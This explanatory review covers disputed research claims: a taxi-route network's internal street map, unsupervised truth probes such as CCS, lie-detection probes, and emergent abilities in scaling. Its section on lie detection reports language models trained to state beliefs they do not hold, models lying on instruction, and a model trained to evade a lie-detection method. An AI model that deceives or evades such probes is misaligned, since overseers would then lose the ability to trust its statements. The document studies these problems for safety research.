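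A map also needs streets. The directions for the intersections show which turns are legal there, but not where each turn leads. The complete set of legal turns was correct for 99.4% of intersections. To test whether the network also represents where turns lead, Beckmann and colleagues used a *street steering test*. They fed the network a short prompt with the usual route information averaged out, inserted the direction for one intersection, and gave it a turn. Then they measured which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

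Beckmann and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each of the eight turns to predict the next intersection from ordinary activations. At intersections left out of the training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the activations also encode latitude and longitude, so a probe might learn roughly how far "north" moves a taxi and work out the next intersection itself. In the steering test, the network has to work it out. In a smaller network, however, the steering test's top-five score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% later in training while the street probes improved. They conclude that success on the steering test is sufficient but not necessary evidence of encoded streets. Their phrase "highly faithful internal map" describes the intersections very well and the streets somewhat less well.

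The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a circular pattern in two dimensions that encodes the bearing from the taxi to its goal. When they removed it, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23%.

### Why a model with a map leaves the road

The network has 1,600 activations per layer and has to distinguish over 4,500 intersections, so the directions representing them can't all be at right angles to each other. Ninety percent of the variation among these directions lies in 244 dimensions. Researchers call this overlapping storage *superposition*. It causes interference, because activating one intersection's direction partly activates others.

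A simplified calculation shows when this causes an error. Let the activations contain the true intersection's direction $u_T$ with strength $s$, plus noise $n$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $u_T$ and the direction $u_W$ of a wrong intersection. The wrong one scores higher when

$$n\cdot(u_W-u_T) > s\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

The right-hand side shrinks when the signal weakens or when the two directions are close together. Errors caused by close directions are mostly harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. A turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is therefore usually legal at the true one too, and the network can recover because it carries its position forward from recent moves.

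Beckmann and colleagues repeated the procedure used to reconstruct the map, which they call the stress test. Its origins and destinations are typically 32 moves apart, while the random walks in the training data usually start only 9 moves from where they end. The network still reached the goal on 81% of rides, but on 8.5% it made a turn with no corresponding street. Over half of those illegal turns came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go, when the signal for the current position drops sharply. Such positions make up 0.1% of all positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the stress test.

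(Vafa and colleagues counted about 20% of this model's stress routes as invalid. The figures agree if their count includes rides that stayed on the streets but never reached the destination.)

Interference between overlapping directions accounts directly for about half of the illegal turns. In 25% of illegal turns, a wrong but related intersection had the strongest activation, and in 24% the right one was strongest but others still raised the probability of an illegal turn. In another 29%, the signal was so weak that the strongest competitor had almost no overlap with the true intersection, which looks more like general noise than interference. The other group, 16%, occurred while a feature that promotes stopping was active. Removing the noise from the position signal cut the probability of illegal turns by between 63% and 90% in all four groups, so the position signal is part of the cause.

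Beckmann and colleagues extend this account to the other two tests. A single forced detour did not especially damage the position signal, but repeated detours left the taxi far from its goal late in the ride. For compression, they inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations indicated the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes, and the failures arose in the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the goal farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Consistent with this, Vafa and colleagues had found in the first paper that the random-walk model scored 100% on compression when they checked only one move ahead.

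In their last experiment, Beckmann and colleagues tested how much of the failure poor localisation explains by adding the correct intersection's direction to the activations after every move. The share of stress rides that stayed on the streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, detour success from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. The edit removed about two-thirds of the shortfall on the stress test, but only a quarter on detours and a third on compression. A better edit might remove more. Poor localisation is a well-supported cause of the failures, but it may not be the only one.

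### What survives of the initial claim

Vafa and colleagues were right, by their own definition, that the random-walk model doesn't recover Manhattan's street map. It generates illegal routes, and a driver who relied on it on a long trip with many detours would sometimes get lost. Beckmann and colleagues reproduce these failures. If their results hold, they overturn the first paper's inference that a model with incoherent routes has an incoherent map, which it made when it called the drawing the model's "implicit street map". A network can hold an accurate map and use it unreliably, so tests of the routes and tests of the map can't replace each other.

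The correction is also narrower than the initial claim. For the two networks trained on shortest paths, the averaging method identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The method may partly explain these low figures, since in a separate comparison a trained probe read the first network's position correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averages. But the street probes also did badly on both networks, so nobody has shown that the networks contain a faithful map. The follow-up did not examine GPT-4 or the other models that solved the seating puzzles.

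As of early October 2026, Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly, and no independent group appears to have checked the new preprint, which is only weeks old. Its code and copies of the networks it used are public, so a check should be fairly easy. The closest earlier work, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), addressed a different question. In it, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data, compared with one for the original network. Their standard version scored 0.65 on compression and 85% on detours, so the original scores were not a fixed limit for networks of this kind. Teoh and colleagues still treated the reconstructed drawings as pictures of each model's internal map, a reading that Beckmann and colleagues reject.

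### Why it took over two years

Any explanation of the delay is conjecture. The amount of work seems a more likely cause than a lack of tools, because the method of subtracting averages was in use by 2023. Nanda could test the Othello claim by relabelling a probe on an eight-layer network. A critic of the taxi claim had to find a map in a 48-layer network and also explain the network's failures, which were real. Beckmann and colleagues say that language models helped them throughout, and that fast coding of preliminary experiments let them explore more hypotheses, so the same project may have taken more work in 2024.

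Researchers may also have been less motivated to follow up on the taxi paper than on the Othello paper, which contradicted an assumption that many interpretability researchers relied on. The taxi paper's striking picture confirmed what sceptics already thought. But sceptical claims don't always go unanswered for this long. In July 2025, Vafa and other colleagues reported that transformers can predict accurately without capturing the underlying physical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) took up that result about seven months later.

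## Whether an unsupervised probe finds what a model takes to be true

Researchers could check the Othello and taxi probes against a known board and a known street map, but nobody has a comparable record of what a language model takes to be true. People's true-or-false labels record their own beliefs, which may differ from the model's. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels. It searches a model's activations for something that follows the same logical rules as truth.

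They initially claimed that this search finds knowledge the model has, even when its output is wrong. Follow-ups appeared over the next twelve months. The last and most far-reaching was *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), in which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argued that the search finds whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be the truth.

The idea attracted attention because a model's output can't always be trusted. A model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't spot. Burns and colleagues also imagine training agents to play Diplomacy, a negotiation game in which players gain by lying. Such an agent might learn to lie convincingly while its activations still differ between true and false statements. A probe that detected this difference would work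 as a lie detector. If it needed no labels, it might work on questions that no human can answer.

### The initial claim: truth has a recognisable structure

The method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from a set of yes-or-no questions. Each question becomes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). The researchers run the model on both and record its activations at the last token. One text is true and the other false, but they also differ in their last word. To remove the effect of the last word, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

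A linear probe followed by a function that squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1 then gives each text a probability $p$ of being true. Training adjusts the probe to lower this loss, averaged over all questions:

$$\left[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\right]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term requires one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. Some worked values:

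| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula doesn't use the correct answers, and the last two rows show that a probe that gets every question wrong has the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe's test answers both as given and reversed, and kept the better result, so no probe could score below 50%. This choice uses one bit of information from the labels and adds only about two percentage points on average for a probe that guesses at random on 400 test questions. They also sketched a way to make the choice without labels.

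They tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The main baseline was *zero-shot* answering, in which the model answers without seeing worked examples. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Zero-shot answering scored 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that balanced the two possible answers. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the adjusted baseline and a probe trained with labels, which scored 83.7%.

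The gain averaged four points but varied between models. On the T5 model, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%, accounting for more than 60% of the total gain. On RoBERTa, it fell from 64.3% to 62.1%. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the adjusted baseline.

The experiment most relevant to lie detection put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. According to a footnote, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result shows that a probe can be more accurate than a model's own answers when the prompt makes those answers worse, but it doesn't show that a probe can detect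 lies.

### The first follow-ups

Farquhar and colleagues cite an early doubt from Huben, who suggested in a December 2022 post that a model able to play many roles might have many truth-like features, any of which CCS could find. Huben did not test this hypothesis. Fabien Roger published experiments in March 2023, about three months after the preprint.

Some of Roger's results supported the method. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each, as one would expect if the model had a general feature related to truth. But the feature wasn't unique. Roger trained a probe, then trained another whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, and continued in this way for 20 rounds, with only a slight fall in accuracy. A user who wants to know what the model believes would still have to choose among these probes, and the loss is little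 help in choosing.

Roger also scored untrained probes with random weights, and they did much better than chance. This is probably because the two texts in a pair are almost identical except that one is true. Once the "Yes" and "No" averages are subtracted, truth is often among the largest remaining differences, so even a random direction picks up some of it. Farquhar and colleagues later adopted random probes as a baseline.

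In May 2023, Scott Emmons drew a related conclusion from numbers already in the original paper. Burns and colleagues had also tried *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. They applied it to the difference between the two activations in each pair and classified the questions by whether they fell above or below zero along that direction. This method uses none of the logical properties of truth, yet it scored 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Burns and colleagues presented this as evidence that truth is a salient feature. Emmons concluded that the pairs accounted for most of the accuracy and the loss contributed little.

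At the end of June, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) published the next follow-up, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested CCS and a 2023 method by Azaria and Mitchell that trains probes on labelled statements, rebuilding both on Meta's LLaMA 30b. The labelled probes did well on scientific facts they hadn't seen, with accuracies of 81% to 83% depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and a set of other negated statements to the training data, accuracy on the negated versions rose only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in plain sentences but not in negated ones.

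CCS failed in a different way. Each test pair was a statement and its negation. The probes reached low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were only 50% to 57% accurate, and 50% is the lowest possible score. In two of the three layers tested, they had simply learned which sentence contained the negation. In one of these layers, they gave plain sentences an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, although only about half of each were true.

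Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but the reported probes had a hidden layer, which may partly explain why it didn't. After the subtraction, the two groups have the same average, so a weighted sum can hardly separate them. A hidden layer can still use other differences, such as how spread out the activations are. Levinstein and Herrmann tried several variants and got similar results, so the hidden layer probably isn't the only reason. The choice of model may also matter. LLaMA generates text one token at a time, and the only model of that type in the original study, GPT-J, had scored just 61.7% with CCS.

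Their conceptual argument doesn't depend on these details. The probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't add up to one, just as they do for truth, and so do those for "true or asserted in textbooks". Adding more rules of probability to the loss would exclude some properties, but far from all of them.

### Why the loss cannot single out truth

Farquhar and colleagues turned this argument into a short proof about CCS. For any yes-or-no feature of the questions, one can build a probe that outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text if a question has the feature, and the reverse if it doesn't. In the four-question example below, the feature is whether the question mentions an animal. Each probe's two outputs are $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$, in that order.

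| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe | Animal probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 81? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Every entry is either 1, 0 or 0, 1, and both have zero loss:

$$[1-(1-0)]^2+\min\{1,0\}^2=0$$

$$[0-(1-1)]^2+\min\{0,1\}^2=0$$

Both probes have zero loss, but the truth probe answers all four questions correctly while the animal probe answers only two correctly, no better than guessing. A probe can answer four questions in $2^4=16$ ways, all with zero loss, and only one matches the truth. The original study typically trained on 600 questions per dataset, which a probe can answer in $2^{600}$ ways, or about $4\times10^{180}$.

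Trained probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the probabilities in between. A probe can be made to give any pattern of answers, with no change in its loss, by replacing $p$ with $1-p$ for both texts of every question on which it disagrees with that pattern. A question with outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for instance, ends up with 0.1 and 0.8. The proof uses a slightly corrected loss, because the second term of the original measures only how close the outputs are to 0. Under the corrected loss, both of these pairs have a loss of 0.02.

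The theorems are about probes that could exist. They don't show that training will find them, or that a linear probe on real activations can express them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The second limit matters because the animal probe has to give a high probability when the question mentions an animal and the text ends in "Yes", or when neither is the case. This is the same kind of matching problem that the black-and-white probes failed to solve in Othello. A linear probe can solve it only if the network already encodes the match along a separate direction. The truth probe has to match the correct answer with the last word in the same way, and that match is obviously useful to a language model. Whether models also encode such matches for irrelevant features is an empirical question.

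### Distracting words and Alice's opinion

Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues suggest that they do. In the first, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, had to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the questions and "Shed" to the rest. They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and also tried PCA and k-means clustering.

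With ordinary prompts, all three methods identified the sentiment well, as in the original study. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means instead sorted the reviews by whether the added word was "banana" or "shed". The CCS probes varied, but a substantial number detected the added word with 100% accuracy.

Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still worked well in these experiments, so the activations had not lost the information about sentiment. (The accuracies given for that probe are on its own training data,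 which makes them somewhat generous.)

The Alice result has more than one interpretation. According to a footnote in the paper, the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text. The prompt also makes it unclear what counts as true. In its last line, a speaker states an opinion, and if everyone copies Alice, that opinion is presumably the same as hers. A probe that tracked the truth of the last line might therefore give Alice's answer too. This weakens the claim that the probe missed the truth, but such a probe would still be of little use to someone who wants to know whether the review is positive or negative.

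In the third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the worked examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly identified the correct topic.

The effects also varied between models. The banana test had less effect on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Alice had to repeat her opinion to that model about five times before the methods clearly tracked it. The model's probes stayed accurate in the experiment on companies. Chinchilla was not trained to follow instructions and is designed to continue whatever text it receives, so it may be especially susceptible to these effects.

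The fourth experiment compared three reasonable prompts, with no added distraction, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, the methods did worse with a plain prompt than with one that asked for literal, carefully researched answers. Such an instruction shouldn't much change the results of a probe that detects the model's knowledge. Without labels, nobody can tell which prompt works best.

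### What Burns and colleagues had claimed

CCS does classify many ordinary questions correctly without labels in training, and Farquhar and colleagues reproduced this result before adding their distractions. But the original explanation for it has not held up. Burns and colleagues justified their method by writing that truth satisfies "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". The proof shows that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the property in their loss, and the success of PCA suggests that the loss wasn't responsible for most of the accuracy.

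The CCS paper's claims about lie detection were more cautious. It describes the results as an initial step and lists the lack of any test on deliberate lying among its limitations. It adds that the method needs a model that actively evaluates whether its input is true, and that nobody knows exactly when models do so. In a companion post the same month, Burns wrote that the paper had not shown how to distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say.

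Burns also addressed the worry about other truth-like features. He expected a model to have only a few, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represented the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and that each set of beliefs will be about as consistent as the model's own. Neither side has counted these features, so this part of the dispute is still open. The critics thank Burns for commenting on their work before they published it.

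Their conclusion that unsupervised methods in general will have this problem is also less well supported than the proof, as they admit, because the theorems apply to one loss and the experiments to three methods that all use the same pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attempted a repair. It notes that removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" may leave some other feature as the most salient one, and changes the normalisation to deal with that. Better normalisation can help when the other feature is a distracting word such as "banana", but it offers no obvious way to separate the model's own view from one the prompt attributes to Alice.

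### Truth and deception probes in 2025 and 2026

Activations may still contain usable information about truth, despite the failure of CCS. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, released in the same month as the main critique, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the correct answer in those cases, even on problems harder than those the probes were trained on. This is close to the situation Burns and colleagues had in mind, although Mallen and Belrose had built in the errors themselves and knew the right answers.

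A disagreement between a probe and a model's output doesn't prove that the model is lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements and found explanations that involve no intent to mislead. For example, the probe may be better at extracting an answer than the model is at giving one.

Burns later helped develop another method for learning without labels, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported that the method could compete with training on human labels for common misconceptions, mathematics and judgements of helpfulness. Its stated purpose is to bring out a model's skills, which researchers can verify more easily than a claim about beliefs because they can score the answers.

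Work on lie detection has mostly moved to probes trained on labelled lies, so researchers have to decide what counts as a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset in which a reply is a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. This definition compares the reply with the model's own usual answer, which removes some of the guesswork about what the model believes. However, it covers only lies the model was told to tell, and the study also scores its probes on other types of lie to test whether they detect lying in general.

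A simple alternative to probing is to ask the model to judge its own statements. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this scored 0.82 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and that it was difficult to clearly improve on that score.

The hardest test so far uses models trained to hold one belief and state another. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 of them and confirmed their hidden beliefs by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. He compared four detectors, two of them probes. On 31 ordinary models that lied when prompted to, all four worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, both probes did much worse, and so did a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words. Only the fourth detector, a judge that read the written reasoning, remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It did well partly because the hidden beliefs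 had been selected for being readable in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic version of Alice's problem. It collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes it tested from earlier work failed to flag the falsehoods. The failures were worst when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same character prompt, where a probe can't succeed by recognising the character and has to respond to the truth of the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted three years earlier that simulated characters would remain a problem for unsupervised methods, and they are evidently still a problem for probes trained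 with labels.

A model might also learn to evade the probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for reading knowledge that a model withholds. A model trained to evade the method succeeded, and the paper recommends using the method only alongside other checks.

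## Whether abilities appear suddenly as language models grow

Unlike the earlier cases, which used activations to study what a network represents, the dispute over emergent abilities concerns what models can do and relies mostly on test scores. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, claimed that some abilities are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that many of these jumps came from the metrics researchers had chosen. The first paper appeared in June 2022 and the second about ten months later, on 28 April 2023.

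### The initial claim: abilities that smaller models lack

As developers increase a language model's size, training data and computing power, its average loss on new text falls predictably along a smooth curve called a *scaling law*, which researchers have traced over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks don't always follow such a curve. Wei and colleagues call an ability *emergent* if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores on a task that requires an emergent ability stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance.

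One graph shows scores on two- and three-digit arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many researchers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of *training compute*, the number of calculations used in training, and then jumped at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but their jump came at 68 billion.

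Another curve comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different design. But Google's PaLM scored above chance with the same basic design, using 540 billion weights and about eight times as much training compute.

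Unexpected jumps in ability worried people concerned with safety. Developers can test a small model before training a large one, but if an ability can be absent at one size and present at the next, testing the small model doesn't rule out a dangerous ability in the large one. Wei and colleagues wrote that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities, such as inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content.

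They also anticipated the objection that followed, writing that a metric that requires a long answer to be exactly right may "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they considered this at best part of the explanation, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose between options. They also couldn't predict from the loss curves where a jump would come.

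"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also did not tie an ability to a fixed model size. It reported that a PaLM model with 62 billion weights was above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models two to three times as large were not. Better data or a better design can evidently lower the size at which an ability appears.

### The follow-up: how a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the smooth loss. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights $N$, with constants $c>0$ and $\alpha<0$:

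$$\mathcal{L}(N)=\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Because the loss is $-\log p$, the probability of getting a single token right is

$$p=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that an answer has $L$ tokens and earns a point only if all of them are right. If errors are independent of one another, the expected score is about $p^L$. A metric that counts wrong tokens instead gives about $L(1-p)$. For an answer of 10 tokens, the two metrics compare as follows:

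| Probability that each token is right | Exact-match score | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes three fewer errors per answer, but its exact-match score gains only about 11 points. A rise from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error per answer but adds about 56 points. On a graph of exact-match scores, small models seem unable to do the task and large models suddenly seem able to, although the underlying skill improved throughout.

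Published scores on three-digit addition illustrate how much the choice of metric can matter. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If every answer consisted of three independent tokens, the accuracy per token would be the cube root of these figures, or 22%, 43% and 93%. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the exact-match score rises about three times as steeply from 13 to 175 billion weights as from 6 to 13 billion, while the accuracy per token rises less steeply over the second interval than the first. This conversion is only an illustration, since many such sums have four digits and a model may treat several digits as one token.

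The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If errors tend to occur together, more answers are entirely right for the same per-token accuracy $p$. In the extreme case, a model gets either every token in an answer right or every token wrong, so the exact-match score equals $p$ and the metric adds no sharpness. How much of a jump the metric explains therefore depends on how errors cluster in practice.

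The formula also doesn't cover multiple-choice tests, where the answer is often a single token. The usual metric for these tests gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability. With two options, a rise from 49% to 51% on the correct one changes the question's score from 0 to 1, while a further rise to 99% adds nothing. The test score averages over many questions, so its curve will be sharp only if many of them cross this threshold at about the same model scale. The *Brier score* avoids the jump on each question. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better.

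Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that a small test can miss a weak ability. A model with $p=0.5$ gets one in 1,024 of the ten-token answers right. On a test of 100 questions it would score exactly zero about 91% of the time, and a researcher would probably conclude that it can't do the task. On 100,000 questions it would get about 98 right. Large gaps between model sizes can also make improvement look sudden. The four GPT-3 models available to Schaeffer and colleagues had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion weights, which leaves a 26-fold gap where the jump appears.

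### Three tests of the explanation

The arithmetic test is the most convincing, because it applies two metrics to the same outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues had the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, after two worked examples. When they scored the outputs by exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When they instead used *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that every model had an exact-match accuracy above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies.

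Most other models with claimed emergent abilities were private, so the next test relied on published BIG-Bench results. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. In Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, over 92% of the BIG-Bench cases appeared under exact string match or the multiple-choice metric. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also used the Brier score to rescore some multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump, and the jumps disappeared. This evidence is direct but limited, since Berti and colleagues count three such tasks and say that one of them had shown no emergence to begin with.

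A few sharp curves should also turn up by chance, because there are so many combinations of tasks, metrics and models. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at about a million, but the figures they give (at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families) multiply to only 88,000, which is still enough to expect some sharp curves by chance.

In the last test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no reported emergent abilities. They trained small autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters or digits showed a similar jump when they had to classify every image in a group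 correctly to score a point. These experiments show that a metric can make smooth improvement look like a jump, but they can't show that this happened in any particular language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of those claimed so far appear to be mirages. The publicity was less careful, with Schaeffer saying in a May 2023 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper received an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, and Schaeffer later co-wrote a proposal for a conference track for critiques. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

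### Whether partial credit misses the point

In the 2023 blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but doesn't think this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would do little to show whether the model can add.

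Wei granted that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. He said researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but could not predict other behaviours even from models trained with half as much.

He also points to curves that the choice of metric doesn't easily explain. On the BIG-Bench task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself has a large kink. On some other tasks, scores fall over several model sizes before they rise sharply. Since $p^L$ rises whenever $p$ does, a steadily rising $p$ can't produce this fall, so some part of the simple model must be wrong for these tasks.

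Berti and colleagues argue that the reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues uses a poor measure of arithmetic, token edit distance. For example, the correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to grade arithmetic by edit distance, but Schaeffer and colleagues used it to test whether the outputs improve gradually, and it doesn't have to be a good measure of arithmetic for that purpose.

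Another objection concerns the graph that shows GPT-3's exact-match accuracy rising smoothly once the test is large enough. Its logarithmic vertical axis makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model look modest. Berti and colleagues are right that such a rise matters to anyone using the model, so it's misleading to write that emergent abilities "evaporate" with better statistics. But the rise isn't evidence against $p^L$, because the formula predicts steep rises like this one.

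Berti and colleagues also find the survey of BIG-Bench too strict. The survey used an *emergence score*, which divides the range of a model family's scores by the median change in score from one model size to the next. By their account, it counted a curve as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have an emergence score of only $(90-5)/10=8.5$, despite an obvious jump. The example supports their complaint, but they suggest a threshold of 20, which would miss it too.

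### A threshold in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them at regular intervals on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

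Scores improved from the beginning on eight of the datasets, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (mathematical word problems). At a loss of 2.2, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is about $e^{-2.2}\approx 11\%$.

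If the metric had created the threshold, it should disappear under a continuous one. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct option, which stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, as the metric explanation would predict. But a model that knows nothing can give each of the four options a probability of 25%, which scores

$$(1-0.25)^2+3\times 0.25^2=0.75$$

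and the trained models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold. A model can improve a bad Brier score by becoming less confident in its guesses, without learning which option is right. This weakens the LaMDA test, where smooth improvement in the Brier score was the evidence that the ability had been growing all along.

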